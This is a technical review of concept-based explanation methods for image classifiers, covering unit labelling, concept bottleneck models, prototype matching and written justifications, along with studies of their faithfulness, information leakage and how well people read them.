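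Training affects how much the model's answer depends on the named attributes. When both stages learned together, the model identified 89.0% of the birds, but replacing half of the concept values at random barely affected it. It could still use extra information in the exact size of the remaining values. A version that learned the stages one after the other identified only 77.1%, and the same replacement nearly destroyed its accuracy. Ramachandram recommends the second version when the concept values have to reflect the attributes they name.

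### Describing a unit from its most active regions

Concept bottleneck models and PEEB are new classifiers, so they can't explain a network that is already in use. To explain an existing network, researchers can attach words to its channels or other units without changing the network.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes a short phrase for each unit. Earlier methods chose labels from a fixed list, usually of objects, parts or materials. MILAN can also describe relations. One unit in a network for classifying scenes responded to grass near animals but not to grass alone, so the label "grass" would have been incomplete.

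MILAN collects the 15 images that activate a unit most and marks the regions where the activation is in the unit's top 1%. A captioning program suggests 50 phrases that could describe what these regions have in common. MILAN ranks each phrase d with the formula

score = log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

where p(d | E) is the probability that a person would use the phrase for this set of regions, E, and p(d) is the probability that they would use it for any unit. The second term favours specific phrases over ones that fit almost everything. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.02 for these regions and 0.01 in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.015 and 0.0001. The scores are about −3.0 and −2.4, so MILAN chooses "grass near animals", even though "animals" is slightly more likely as a description of the regions.

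MILAN learned to produce its phrases from descriptions written by workers on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They described about 20,000 units from seven networks, with three people describing each unit. MILAN's phrases agreed with people's descriptions better than labels from a fixed list did, even on units from a network it had not seen in training. But it missed the cupcakes in a unit for dog faces and cupcakes, and it mistook brass instruments for noodle dishes. Sometimes it described the surroundings instead of the marked region. *CoSy* (2024) notes that MILAN's dependence on this one set of descriptions limits its use for other kinds of image.

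### Comparing units with text

A phrase from MILAN describes a unit in general. It might identify a channel for reddish feathers without showing whether that channel affected the answer for the bluebird. SemanticLens, from Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, makes this connection:

1. It collects images that strongly activate a unit, about 30 in the ImageNet experiments. Concept Relevance Propagation finds the part of each image that the unit responded to, and SemanticLens crops the image to it.
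2. A network such as CLIP turns the crops into embeddings. Their average, u, represents the unit.
3. The same network turns each candidate label into an embedding, t. SemanticLens compares the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular: cos(u, t) = u · t / (|u| |t|).
4. For an individual image, Concept Relevance Propagation calculates how much the unit contributed to the answer. It can also draw the unit's concept map.

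In step 3, SemanticLens subtracts the unit's similarity to an empty text from its similarity to each label. Suppose a unit has a similarity of 0.31 to "reddish feathers", 0.24 to "blue feathers" and 0.20 to the empty text. The labels score 0.11 and 0.04, so the unit gets the label "reddish feathers". If no label scores above zero, the unit stays unnamed and a person has to look at its examples.

The comparison also works in reverse, so a user can search for "watermark" and get the units that respond most to watermarks. Dreyer and colleagues used this to examine how a network recognised oxen. They listed valid features, such as curved horns, and spurious ones, such as palm trees. They found that the network used units for palm trees, carts and Indian people, which often appear in photographs of oxen pulling loads or ploughing.

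They then tested the finding with artificial pictures that contained these things but no ox. When a picture contained only one of the three, the network's score for "ox" stayed well below its score for real oxen. When a picture contained all three, "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time. This is better evidence than the labels alone because it shows that the named features can affect the output.

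The words in SemanticLens come from the user's list, and the matches depend on what the comparison network treats as similar. Dreyer and colleagues point out that a zebra's stripes and a striped fish may have similar embeddings, even though the classifier may use these features to tell the two animals apart.

### Newer ways to name a unit

An image often contains several things that could explain why a unit responded. A unit for cartons may get the label "cat" if cats are sitting in most of the cartons. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, extend SemanticLens to deal with this. For each image that activates the unit, they find a similar one that doesn't, such as a cat without a carton. They then remove some of what the two embeddings share:

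v = p − γ (p · n) n

Here p is the embedding of the active image, n is the embedding of the inactive one, and γ sets how much to remove. Suppose the first number stands for "carton" and the second for "cat", with p = (0.6, 0.8) and n = (0, 1). Before the subtraction, "cat" fits the active image better. With γ = 1, the result is (0.6, 0), which leaves only "carton". Real embeddings don't separate so neatly, and removing too much can also erase part of the right concept. Bouanani and colleagues found that adding inactive examples made labels more specific and a better match for the units' behaviour.

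*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) tests labels for a unit while searching for them. A language model proposes a label, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and LINE measures how strongly the unit responds to them. The language model then uses the results to propose another label. After ten rounds, LINE also tries a broader term that covers the best labels so far. For one unit, the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting", and the final step suggested "physical exercise".

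In a standard test, the units responded more to new generated pictures of LINE's label than to unrelated images about 95% of the time, a much higher rate than for the older methods. The test somewhat favours LINE, because LINE also uses generated pictures to choose its labels. When the researchers instead compared activations with how well each image matched the label, an older method did better than LINE on both networks trained to recognise scenes. LINE scores whole pictures, so tying its label to a place in the image requires a concept map or something similar.

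Researchers now often leave the labeling entirely to a general vision-language model, which takes in images and text and writes text. In *Through the LENS* (2026), such a model receives crops from the places where a component was active, each with an importance score, and writes one short description. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) tried giving the describing model images with and without heatmaps on top. A model then used the description to sort new examples by whether they activated the unit. In early results, adding heatmaps typically raised the sorting score, which has a maximum of 1, by about 0.2. Showing a model where a unit responded seems to help it find the right words.

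### Writing a justification and pointing to the evidence

The third method explains one answer in an ordinary sentence. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system that answered questions about photographs and named the activities in them. When asked whether a meal was healthy, it could answer "no", mention the hot dog and highlight it in the photo.

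The system first answers the question. A second component takes the image, the question and the answer, and calculates a map of weights over a 14 by 14 grid. This map is the pointing part of the explanation. The component uses the weighted image features to write the sentence one word at a time.

The system's words come from people's explanations. Park and colleagues collected explanations for 32,886 question-and-answer pairs and 18,030 photographs of activities. The system learned where to point without being told, only because looking at the right place helped it write sentences like the ones people had written.

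The maps correlated moderately with regions that other people had marked as evidence (0.34 for questions and 0.39 for activities). The answering component's own map correlated less with those regions (0.22 and 0.01), so the explanation may highlight what a person would find convincing instead of what the system used to choose its answer. *Attentive Explanations* (2016), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that the system need not attend to the same evidence when it justifies an answer as when it chooses one.

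Park and colleagues also asked people to guess whether the system had answered correctly. They saw the image, the question, the right answer and the explanation, but not the system's answer. Half of the system's answers were correct.

| Explanation | Questions | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Sentence from a version that could not point | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Sentence and pointing | 70.0% | 80.5% |

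The explanations clearly helped, but people may not have learned much about how the system worked, because it wrote each sentence to fit its own answer. If the right answer was "mowing the lawn" and the sentence mentioned a vacuum cleaner, people could tell that the system was wrong without knowing why.

A single vision-language model can now answer, explain and point. Many can write the coordinates of a box or a point as part of their text. For the bluebird, the output might contain the phrase "rusty breast" followed by four numbers for the edges of a box. The model learns to write both the words and the coordinates from its training data, and the coordinates don't measure which pixels affected the answer.

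These models write text one piece at a time, and each piece can depend on the ones before it. An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced that answer. If the model writes "blue back, rusty breast" before naming the species, those words can affect which species it names, but the image alone may still have determined the answer.

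## Is the richer explanation true of the model?

A where-and-what explanation contains more information than a heatmap, so more of it can be wrong. Suppose a concept bottleneck model identifies an Eastern Bluebird partly by its "rusty throat". The evidence for that concept may come from elsewhere in the image, and the concept's score may carry information about something other than the throat's colour. Prototypes and written justifications have their own faults. A model can have any of these faults and still be accurate, so researchers need to test faithfulness separately from accuracy.

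### Concepts predicted from the wrong place

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) made heatmaps for individual concepts in a bird classifier. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened whether the researchers trained the model's two stages together or independently. They acknowledge that the heatmap methods, rather than the models, may be at fault.

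A heatmap for one concept can also look right by coincidence. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that heatmaps often marked the bird's eye as relevant whichever concept the model was predicting. Someone who saw only the heatmap for an eye concept would wrongly conclude that the model used the eye specifically for that concept.

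Hiding part of the image is a more direct test. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out the body part that a concept describes and measured how much the concept's score changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then did the same with parts that belong to other concepts. The average change was 0.113 for the matching part and 0.107 for the others, so which part they hid hardly mattered. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail's colour with the tail blacked out, presumably from the head and body.

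Correlations between body parts are not the only cause. Raman and colleagues also drew artificial images in which each position held either a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so one shape gave no information about another. They then searched for the pixel changes outside a shape's position that most changed the model's prediction for that shape. The predictions changed by at least 0.4 on average in every model, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest ones. Ordinary photographs are unlikely to contain such changes, but the result shows that the models had not learned to ignore the rest of the image.

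For birds, Saralajew and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the training labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species, even one that shows only the head. A network can therefore get every concept right by recognising the species, and the head is useful for that.

They built a model that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, which shows exactly where the evidence came from but doesn't make the model use the right place. The patch was close to the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. When they trained the model on labels for individual photographs instead, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, but still only 8% for tails and 4% for legs.

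Concept embedding models, which represent each concept internally as a list of numbers, have a different problem. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that a concept describes, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on average, barely more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and the concept scores would give a user almost no reason for the change. Raman and colleagues had found equally small changes in these models' scores, but were more hopeful because the models did better on the artificial images.

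If a model infers the tail's colour from the head, the concept means "this looks like a species with a red tail" rather than "this tail is red". The inference is usually correct, and a birdwatcher might make it too, but it can be wrong for a bird with unusual plumage, which is when a user would most want to check. Correcting the concept's score may also have an unexpected effect, because the model has learned to treat that score as evidence of the species.

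Several researchers have tried to measure or correct the locations. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) scores whether the region behind each concept matches a part that people have marked. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, give each concept a prototype and train the model to predict the concept from regions that resemble the prototype. They also found that a model can do well at choosing the right concepts but badly at locating them, or the reverse. VLG-CBM, an earlier model, mostly relied on concepts that were in the image but located them poorly, while another model located concepts better but relied more often on absent ones.

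### Scores that contain more than the concept

Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information that doesn't belong to the concept. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives the example of a model that must tell even digits from odd ones using only the concepts "4" and "5". The images contain no 4s or 5s, so the correct value of both concepts is always "no", which doesn't help with the task. But the model outputs probabilities. If it gives "4" a probability of 0.03 for even digits and 0.01 for odd ones, its second stage can use that difference to tell them apart.

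Rounding the scores to yes or no removes this kind of signal. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested models on artificial data whose concepts had nothing to do with the answer. Their accuracy was high with probabilities but fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, with rounded values. Rounding does not fully solve the problem, because if every photograph of a species has the same labels, a model can recognise the species first and then output its whole pattern of yes and no values.

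A formal definition uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If Cᵢ is the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ the model's prediction of it and Y the correct answer, the concept leaks information about the answer when

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) scores this difference, and also scores how much information the predicted concepts contain about one another. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a simpler test. It trains one classifier on the true values of the concepts least related to the answer, and another on the model's predictions of the same concepts. If the second classifier does better, the predictions contain information that the true values don't.

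Margeloiu and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in knee X-rays. They trained models with only one concept each and measured the typical error in the arthritis grade. When both stages were trained together, the error was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept. A predictor given the concept's true value did worse, with errors between 0.59 and 0.80. Models with independently trained stages had errors much closer to this predictor's, so the extra information came mainly from training the concept scores to improve the final answer.

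Saralajew and colleagues asked how accurate a bird classifier could be if it used only the concepts. A classifier given people's concept labels for each photograph identified 37.5% of the birds, while common bottleneck models exceed 70%. A classifier using only the concepts might do better than 37.5%, because the labels contain mistakes and a yes-or-no label can't express degrees. But the gap is large enough to ask where the rest of the bottleneck models' accuracy comes from.

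They found two sources of leakage. The first was information that bypassed the visible scores in a concept embedding model. The model identified 76.9% of the birds, but a simple classifier given only its concept scores identified 69.7%. Most of the missing information was in the internal lists of numbers, which users don't see. The second source was the scores themselves. When a model could use the whole image for each concept, its scores were enough to identify 72% of the birds. The figure fell to 43% when the model could use only small patches, so using the wrong place is also a major cause of leakage.

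A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model is using its concepts. In a comparison in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard bottleneck model scored 0.0523 for leakage about the answer, while a model called ECBM scored 0.0017. ECBM scored lower because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores had little to do with the answer.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. For example, a model will struggle to recognise reptiles if nobody has included "scales". The paper calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information while keeping each named concept in a separate place, where a user can correct it. To encourage benign leakage, training adds a penalty for wrong answers that the model gives after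 receiving the true concept values.

In one experiment, a model had 22 named bird concepts and 500 extra numbers without names. It identified 73.3% of the birds, while a model restricted to the 22 concepts identified 47.6%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and correcting the first model's concepts made it more accurate. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as two training runs of the restricted model shared (4.5). Without the penalty, they shared only 2.0.

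This is good evidence that a leaky model can respond sensibly to corrections, but the named concepts still don't fully account for its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain any model's answer. But the restricted model's concept scores do determine its answer, even though it is less accurate. Leakage may be worth accepting for the accuracy, provided the explanation shows how much of the answer came from the unnamed part. MCD, which splits a score into concepts and a leftover, shows this for ordinary networks.

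### Patches that only the model finds similar

A prototype model's explanation shows a patch of the image beside the stored patch it matched, and the viewer naturally assumes that the model found them similar for reasons the viewer can see. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption on ProtoPNet in two ways.

They first tried to make the model match a prototype to the wrong part of a bird. For example, they took a photograph in which ProtoPNet had matched a prototype of a head to the bird's head, and added noise too faint for people to notice. The model then matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity, and still classified the species correctly. They repeated the attack on 200 photographs, trying up to five prototypes in each, and moved at least one match in 99.5% of the photographs with one version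 of ProtoPNet and 93.0% with another.

Someone has to design this noise, so we can learn little from it about ordinary photographs. The second experiment used a flaw that can easily occur in real data. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the images of half the species as heavily compressed JPEG files and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. Compression left marks that people can hardly see. The model identified about 80% of the birds when the test images had the same mixture of compression, but only 45% to 50% when none were compressed. Similarity to the prototypes also dropped sharply in the uncompressed images. The explanation had shown matching heads and wings, but the match depended partly on the compression marks.

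Both problems have partial remedies. Training on images with deliberately added noise reduced the attack's success rate to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also reduced the models' accuracy on normal images from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. Compressing random training images from every species worked better. Accuracy was then 74% to 78% with or without compression, and the similarity scores became much steadier. But someone must first suspect that compression is a problem. Nauta and colleagues altered hue, texture and shape, and their method also reveals only the properties that someone chose to alter.

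Hoffmann and colleagues say that the explanations are usually understandable, and they don't reject prototypes. They worry more about medical images, where people would find it harder to spot a match that makes no sense than they do with birds.

### Justifications that are only plausible

A written justification can be fluent and correct about the image but unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Park and colleagues trained their system on people's explanations, but the training didn't check whether the system's explanations matched how it computed its answers. If the system recognised a baseball game by the green field, it could still write about the bat, because people mention bats.

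Checking the sentence against the photograph won't reveal this, since the bat may well be there. A better test is to edit the bat out and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the bat wasn't necessary, although the model may have used it along with other evidence. Another test is to give the writing component a wrong answer. If it justifies that answer just as fluently, its fluency isn't evidence that an answer is well founded.

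The best remedy is to make the answer depend on the words, as PEEB does. But such a model can still match a phrase to the wrong feature, so the tests for location and leakage apply here too.

### Testing concepts and their names

**Deletion and insertion** tests, which Fel and colleagues used for CRAFT, remove or add concepts one at a time to check whether an explanation ranks them in the right order of importance. Suppose the score for "chain saw" is 10, and the blade contributes 6, the engine 3 and the trees 1. Removing them in that order lowers the score to 4, 1 and 0, an average of 1.7. The reverse order gives 9, 6 and 0, an average of 5. The first ranking is better because the score falls faster.

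A good result shows that the concepts affect the output and that the ranking is better than the alternative, but not that "blade" is the right name or that the map marks the right pixels. Removing a concept can also produce activations that no real image would cause, and the network may respond to these erratically. Similar tests that remove pixels have the same weakness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) that their results depend on how the researcher alters the pixels, and that different versions of the test can disagree.

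If an explanation attributes an answer to a channel for stripes, a researcher can set that channel to zero. A large drop in the score for striped animals, with little change for others, would be strong evidence that the network needs the channel. A small drop is harder to interpret, because other channels may make up for the loss. GoogLeNet, for example, has several detectors for floppy ears. Even a large drop doesn't confirm that the channel detects stripes, because it may detect something that usually accompanies them.

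**Scoring a description.** *CoSy* tests a unit's description by having an image generator draw pictures of it, then comparing the unit's activations on these pictures with its activations on unrelated images. One of its scores is the probability that a random picture of the description activates the unit more than a random unrelated image does, so 0.5 means the description is no better than chance. A high score shows that the described thing activates the unit, as long as the generator draws it properly, but doesn't show what else activates it. For example, "dog face" could get an excellent score for a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. The test also can't show whether the unit affects the network's answer.

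Tests with a planted feature, such as the hospital tag or the captions, come closest to having a known right answer, provided that the network uses the feature. Baer and colleagues point out that high accuracy alone doesn't prove that it does. Planted features also tend to be simple and easy to locate, so an explanation method that finds a tag may still miss the shape of a leaf.

### Does a more correct explanation help people?

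Researchers usually assume that more faithful explanations help people understand a model better. Earlier experiments couldn't test this properly because they compared heatmap methods that also differed in appearance and complexity. Baer and colleagues kept the appearance the same and varied only how correct the heatmaps were.

The researchers replaced photographs with artificial curves so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each curve was 200 points long and wandered up and down at random. Somewhere in it, the researchers added a 30-point-wide peak for class A or valley for class B. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to find the one that mattered. The heatmap showed the location but not the class. The researchers simulated the AI instead of using a real model, and it always followed the rule, so they knew the correct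 explanation exactly.

The 200 participants lived in the UK or the US and had at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw heatmaps of one kind, with 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted region in the right place. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves and learned after each one whether they were right. They then predicted 20 more without feedback, with the heatmaps still visible. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

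| Correctness of heatmap | Participants | Correct predictions | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People did significantly worse with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, perhaps because people were already close to guessing. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 percentage points, but the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues conclude that there may be a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which the explanations stop being useful.

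Individual results varied widely around these averages. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers, while many others scored close to chance. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 75%. Less correct heatmaps therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

People who predicted accurately couldn't always explain the rule. Of the 23 who did well with correct heatmaps, 12 described it correctly, 9 described a different pattern and 2 reported none. Some may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words. People's ratings of their own understanding were also unreliable. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the two least correct kinds, 40% and 37% agreed, although these groups predicted barely better than guessing.

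The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the poor ones misled people or just didn't help them. Its percentages measure overlap with a known region, so they don't correspond to the scores from deletion or insertion tests. The study also tested only one kind of error, a heatmap shifted to one side. Participants could still see whether the highlighted part of the curve was a peak or a valley, so the results don't show how much harm a wrong name or a leaky concept would do.

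## Can people read a richer explanation correctly?

A faithful explanation is useful only if people read it correctly. To read a concept-based explanation, a person has to recognise what each concept stands for, usually from a few example images, and then work out what it implies about the model. Suppose a network recognises wolves partly by a concept whose examples all show snow. A reader might mistake the concept for "white fur", or might recognise the snow but wrongly accept it as a reasonable sign of a wolf.

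### Recognising a concept

Fel and colleagues tested the concepts from CRAFT on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 people with no particular knowledge of computer vision. In the first test, participants saw five crops from images of the same category. Four showed one concept and the fifth, the intruder, showed another. The researchers used both ordinary concepts and the sub-concepts that CRAFT produces by splitting a concept at an earlier layer. In the second test, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose the group that suited it better.

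| Test | Experts | Lay people | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder among concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% | 20% |
| Found the intruder among sub-concepts | 74.8% | 67.0% | 20% |
| Chose the sub-concept as the better fit | 76.1% | 75.0% | 50% |

Both groups did far better than guessing. Splitting the concepts helped lay people find the intruder (p = 0.043), but the smaller gain among experts may be due to chance (p = 0.18). The second test is weaker evidence, because the members of a narrower group will usually look more alike. Neither test required people to know what a concept represented. Someone can pick out an intruder because it is the only green crop, without knowing what the other four have in common.

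Grobrügge and colleagues used a harder task to test HU-MCD, which cuts images along the outlines of objects. Their 41 participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted, next to five concepts from the same category. They were asked which concept the region belonged to, and could pick up to three or none. They also marked which concepts they could recognise and described those in one or two words. Elisha and colleagues gave 58 people the same kind of task to test ConEx, which starts from named attributes. Both studies compared their method with the older ACE and MCD.

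| Study | Method | Regions matched correctly | Concepts marked as recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 people | HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% |
| 41 people | ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| 41 people | MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% |
| 58 people | ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% |
| 58 people | ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% |
| 58 people | MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% |

HU-MCD and ConEx were clearly better than the older methods, but we can't tell from the table which of the two is better. ACE scored 43% in one study and 58% in the other, so a difference of two points between the studies means little. Grobrügge and colleagues also excluded anyone who matched fewer than 20% of the regions, which raises the averages slightly.

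People considered about half or more of MCD's concepts recognisable but matched only about a third of the regions. Grobrügge and colleagues found that MCD's concepts for a category often looked very similar. When they counted only the concepts that a participant had described differently from the others on the screen, the share of recognisable concepts fell from 50.3% to 38.4% for MCD and from 67.1% to 61.0% for HU-MCD. If two concepts both look like "zebra stripes", a reader can name each of them without knowing what distinguishes them for the model. A study that measures only whether people recognise a concept would not detect this problem.

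It isn't surprising that people recognise the concepts from HU-MCD and ConEx, since both methods rely on programs that outline objects as people would.

### Single channels or mixtures of channels

Concept Relevance Propagation usually treats each channel as one concept, while CRAFT looks for mixtures of channels. The choice matters because neural networks may represent more patterns than they have channels, a property called superposition. Some channels would then have to respond to several unrelated patterns, and their example images would look jumbled.

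In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared channels and mixtures in three online experiments. For each of 80 channels from a network, they collected the 300 images that activated it most and used CRAFT to find ten mixtures in the same layer. They then paired the channel with the mixture that was most often the strongest of the ten in those images. The mixtures affected the network's output at least as much as the channels did, so the experiments didn't pair important channels with irrelevant mixtures.

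Each participant completed 40 trials, either all on channels or all on mixtures. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activated the channel or mixture, nine contrasting images and two new images. The participant had to choose the new image that shared a pattern with the first nine. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Experiment | Network | Participants | Channels | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
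| 1 | ResNet50 | 133 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| 2, with matched contrast images | ResNet50 | 130 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| 3, with matched contrast images | VGG16 | 129 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Mixtures were significantly easier to recognise in all three experiments. In the first, people could sometimes answer by elimination. If the contrasting images were mostly of monkeys, they could choose the new image without a monkey and never find the pattern. To prevent this in the later experiments, Colin and colleagues took the contrasting images from the same categories as the activating ones, or from closely related ones. With this change, the advantage of mixtures in ResNet50 grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points. However, when the researchers looked through the trials, they found that the change had only partly solved the problem.

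People recognised mixtures from later layers more easily than those from earlier layers, but channels showed no significant trend across layers. ResNet50 seemed easier to understand than VGG16 when people saw mixtures, but the two were about equal when people saw channels. Comparing two networks by their channels alone can therefore be misleading.

Dey (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, reached a similar conclusion with another kind of mixture, principal components, which are the main directions in which a layer's activations vary. The evidence fairly consistently favors mixtures, but the gain is moderate and single channels are still quite readable. Grouping channels might also raise the low clarity ratings that people have given explanations from Concept Relevance Propagation.

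### Judging what the model has understood

People recognise a concept most easily when the example images show one thing, such as a beak, but some decisions depend on a whole situation. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, studied how people read concepts that represent situations, using a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. The 33 participants saw a photograph, the AI's decision, a heatmap over the people in the scene and five image snippets that supposedly showed what the AI had seen there. They then rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

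Müller varied how the snippets matched the photograph. The middle column gives the snippets for a photograph of someone walking on the tracks, and the ratings are averages over all the scenes.

| Type of concept | Example snippets | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Generalised | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
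| Wrong location | People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans | 31.9 |

Participants noticed when the AI seemed to ignore where people were in relation to the tracks. However, Müller had expected them to rate generalised concepts as highly as precise ones. An AI that groups walking, standing and sitting on the tracks together has arguably understood the danger better than one that looks only for walking. But participants rated it no higher than an AI that consistently got the action wrong. When they explained their ratings, they often complained that the snippets didn't match the photograph closely enough, and never that the match was too close.

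The participants also wrote a short label for each concept. When the snippets had only a surface feature like clothing in common, just 42% of the labels mentioned such a feature. Some people wrote "person" or "man". The low ratings show that participants could see something was wrong, but a developer who needs to fix the model has to know what it was using instead.

Whether people agreed with the AI's decision also had a large effect on their ratings. They gave the AI average ratings of 44 to 51 when they agreed with it, even if its concepts were irrelevant, but only 33 to 41 when they disagreed, even if its concepts were precise. The instructions let participants take the decision into account, so they were not wrong to do so. This makes a rating of the AI a poor measure of what someone has understood from its explanation.

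### Missing a spurious background

Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested whether people would object to an AI that relied on something irrelevant. They used the railway task again, with 59 new participants and five whole scenes as concept images. A scene could match the classified photograph in the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced, their action or the background. The first three mattered for danger, but the background was irrelevant because all the photographs came from the same railway testing facility and their backgrounds differed only superficially.

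The concept images were supposed to activate the AI in a similar way to the photograph. If the AI ignores the background, these images should show many different backgrounds. If they all show the same background, the AI is probably using it and may fail when the background changes. A careful reader should therefore give higher ratings when the relevant features stay the same and the background varies.

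| Feature | Rating when the feature stayed the same | Rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants clearly preferred images that kept the three relevant features. The background made no significant difference to their ratings (p = 0.10), and the slight difference was in the wrong direction. For 40 of the 59 participants, the background changed the average rating by less than five points. Another 14 preferred the same background, and only 5 preferred varied ones, so the lack of a significant difference was not due to two opposing groups cancelling each other out.

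The results were worse when the AI seemed to have missed the most important feature. When the distance from the tracks varied, people gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. We would expect that combination from a model that has learned a shortcut, using the background instead of the danger. Participants may have given the higher ratings because they wanted the AI to get at least something right.

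An instruction video had warned participants that concept images could be too similar, which raised doubts about whether the AI would recognise other images. Müller and Klausing suspect that participants replaced the hard question of what the AI relied on with the easier one of which features mattered for danger. Participants may then have ignored the background because it didn't matter for danger.

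This matters for finding spurious features, which is one of the main reasons to use concept-based explanations. In other experiments, people have found such features, but usually ones that fit in a small patch, such as a watermark. When the concept images are whole scenes, no patch isolates the background, so the reader has to notice that it repeats across several images and then treat the repetition as a reason to trust the model less. In practice the clue would also be much harder to notice, because the images might all show the countryside, or sunny weather, without ever repeating a scene.

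Both railway studies have important limits. They simulated the AI and its explanations, and their participants were not railway or AI experts. Participants rated the AI's performance, so some may have realised that the AI used the background and decided not to mark it down. Asking them whether the AI would still recognise the same danger at a different station would have tested their understanding more directly.

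### When the concepts depend on the labelled images

Concepts that come from the wrong images can mislead even a careful reader. Many methods that explain a model in words need a collection of images in which people have labelled objects and parts. They run the model on these images and look for labels that correlate with its answers. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested how much the choice of collection matters by using two, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

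In the simplest method, a weighted sum of the labelled concepts predicts the network's answer. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when the labels came from the ADE20k dataset, but plaything and road when they came from Pascal. Dog was among the main concepts for "corn field" with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

Two other methods had the same problem. The first names the units of a network, and it gave 60 of 123 units very different names depending on the collection. For example, it named one unit "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The second finds a direction in the network for each concept. For 32 concepts, the directions from the two collections had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, although each direction usually detected its concept well in the collection it came from.

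Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections differ too much in what they contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Someone looking for spurious features might see "dog" in the explanation of "corn field" and conclude that the network is biased, when "dog" is there only because of the images chosen for the explanation.

They also questioned whether networks can detect the concepts well enough to use them. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" assumes that the network can recognise both. They trained simple classifiers to detect each labelled concept from a network's internal features. They scored each classifier by average precision, which is higher when it ranks images with the concept above those without it, and adjusted the scores for how common each concept was. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5%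 for the scenes they were supposed to explain. For birds, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species.

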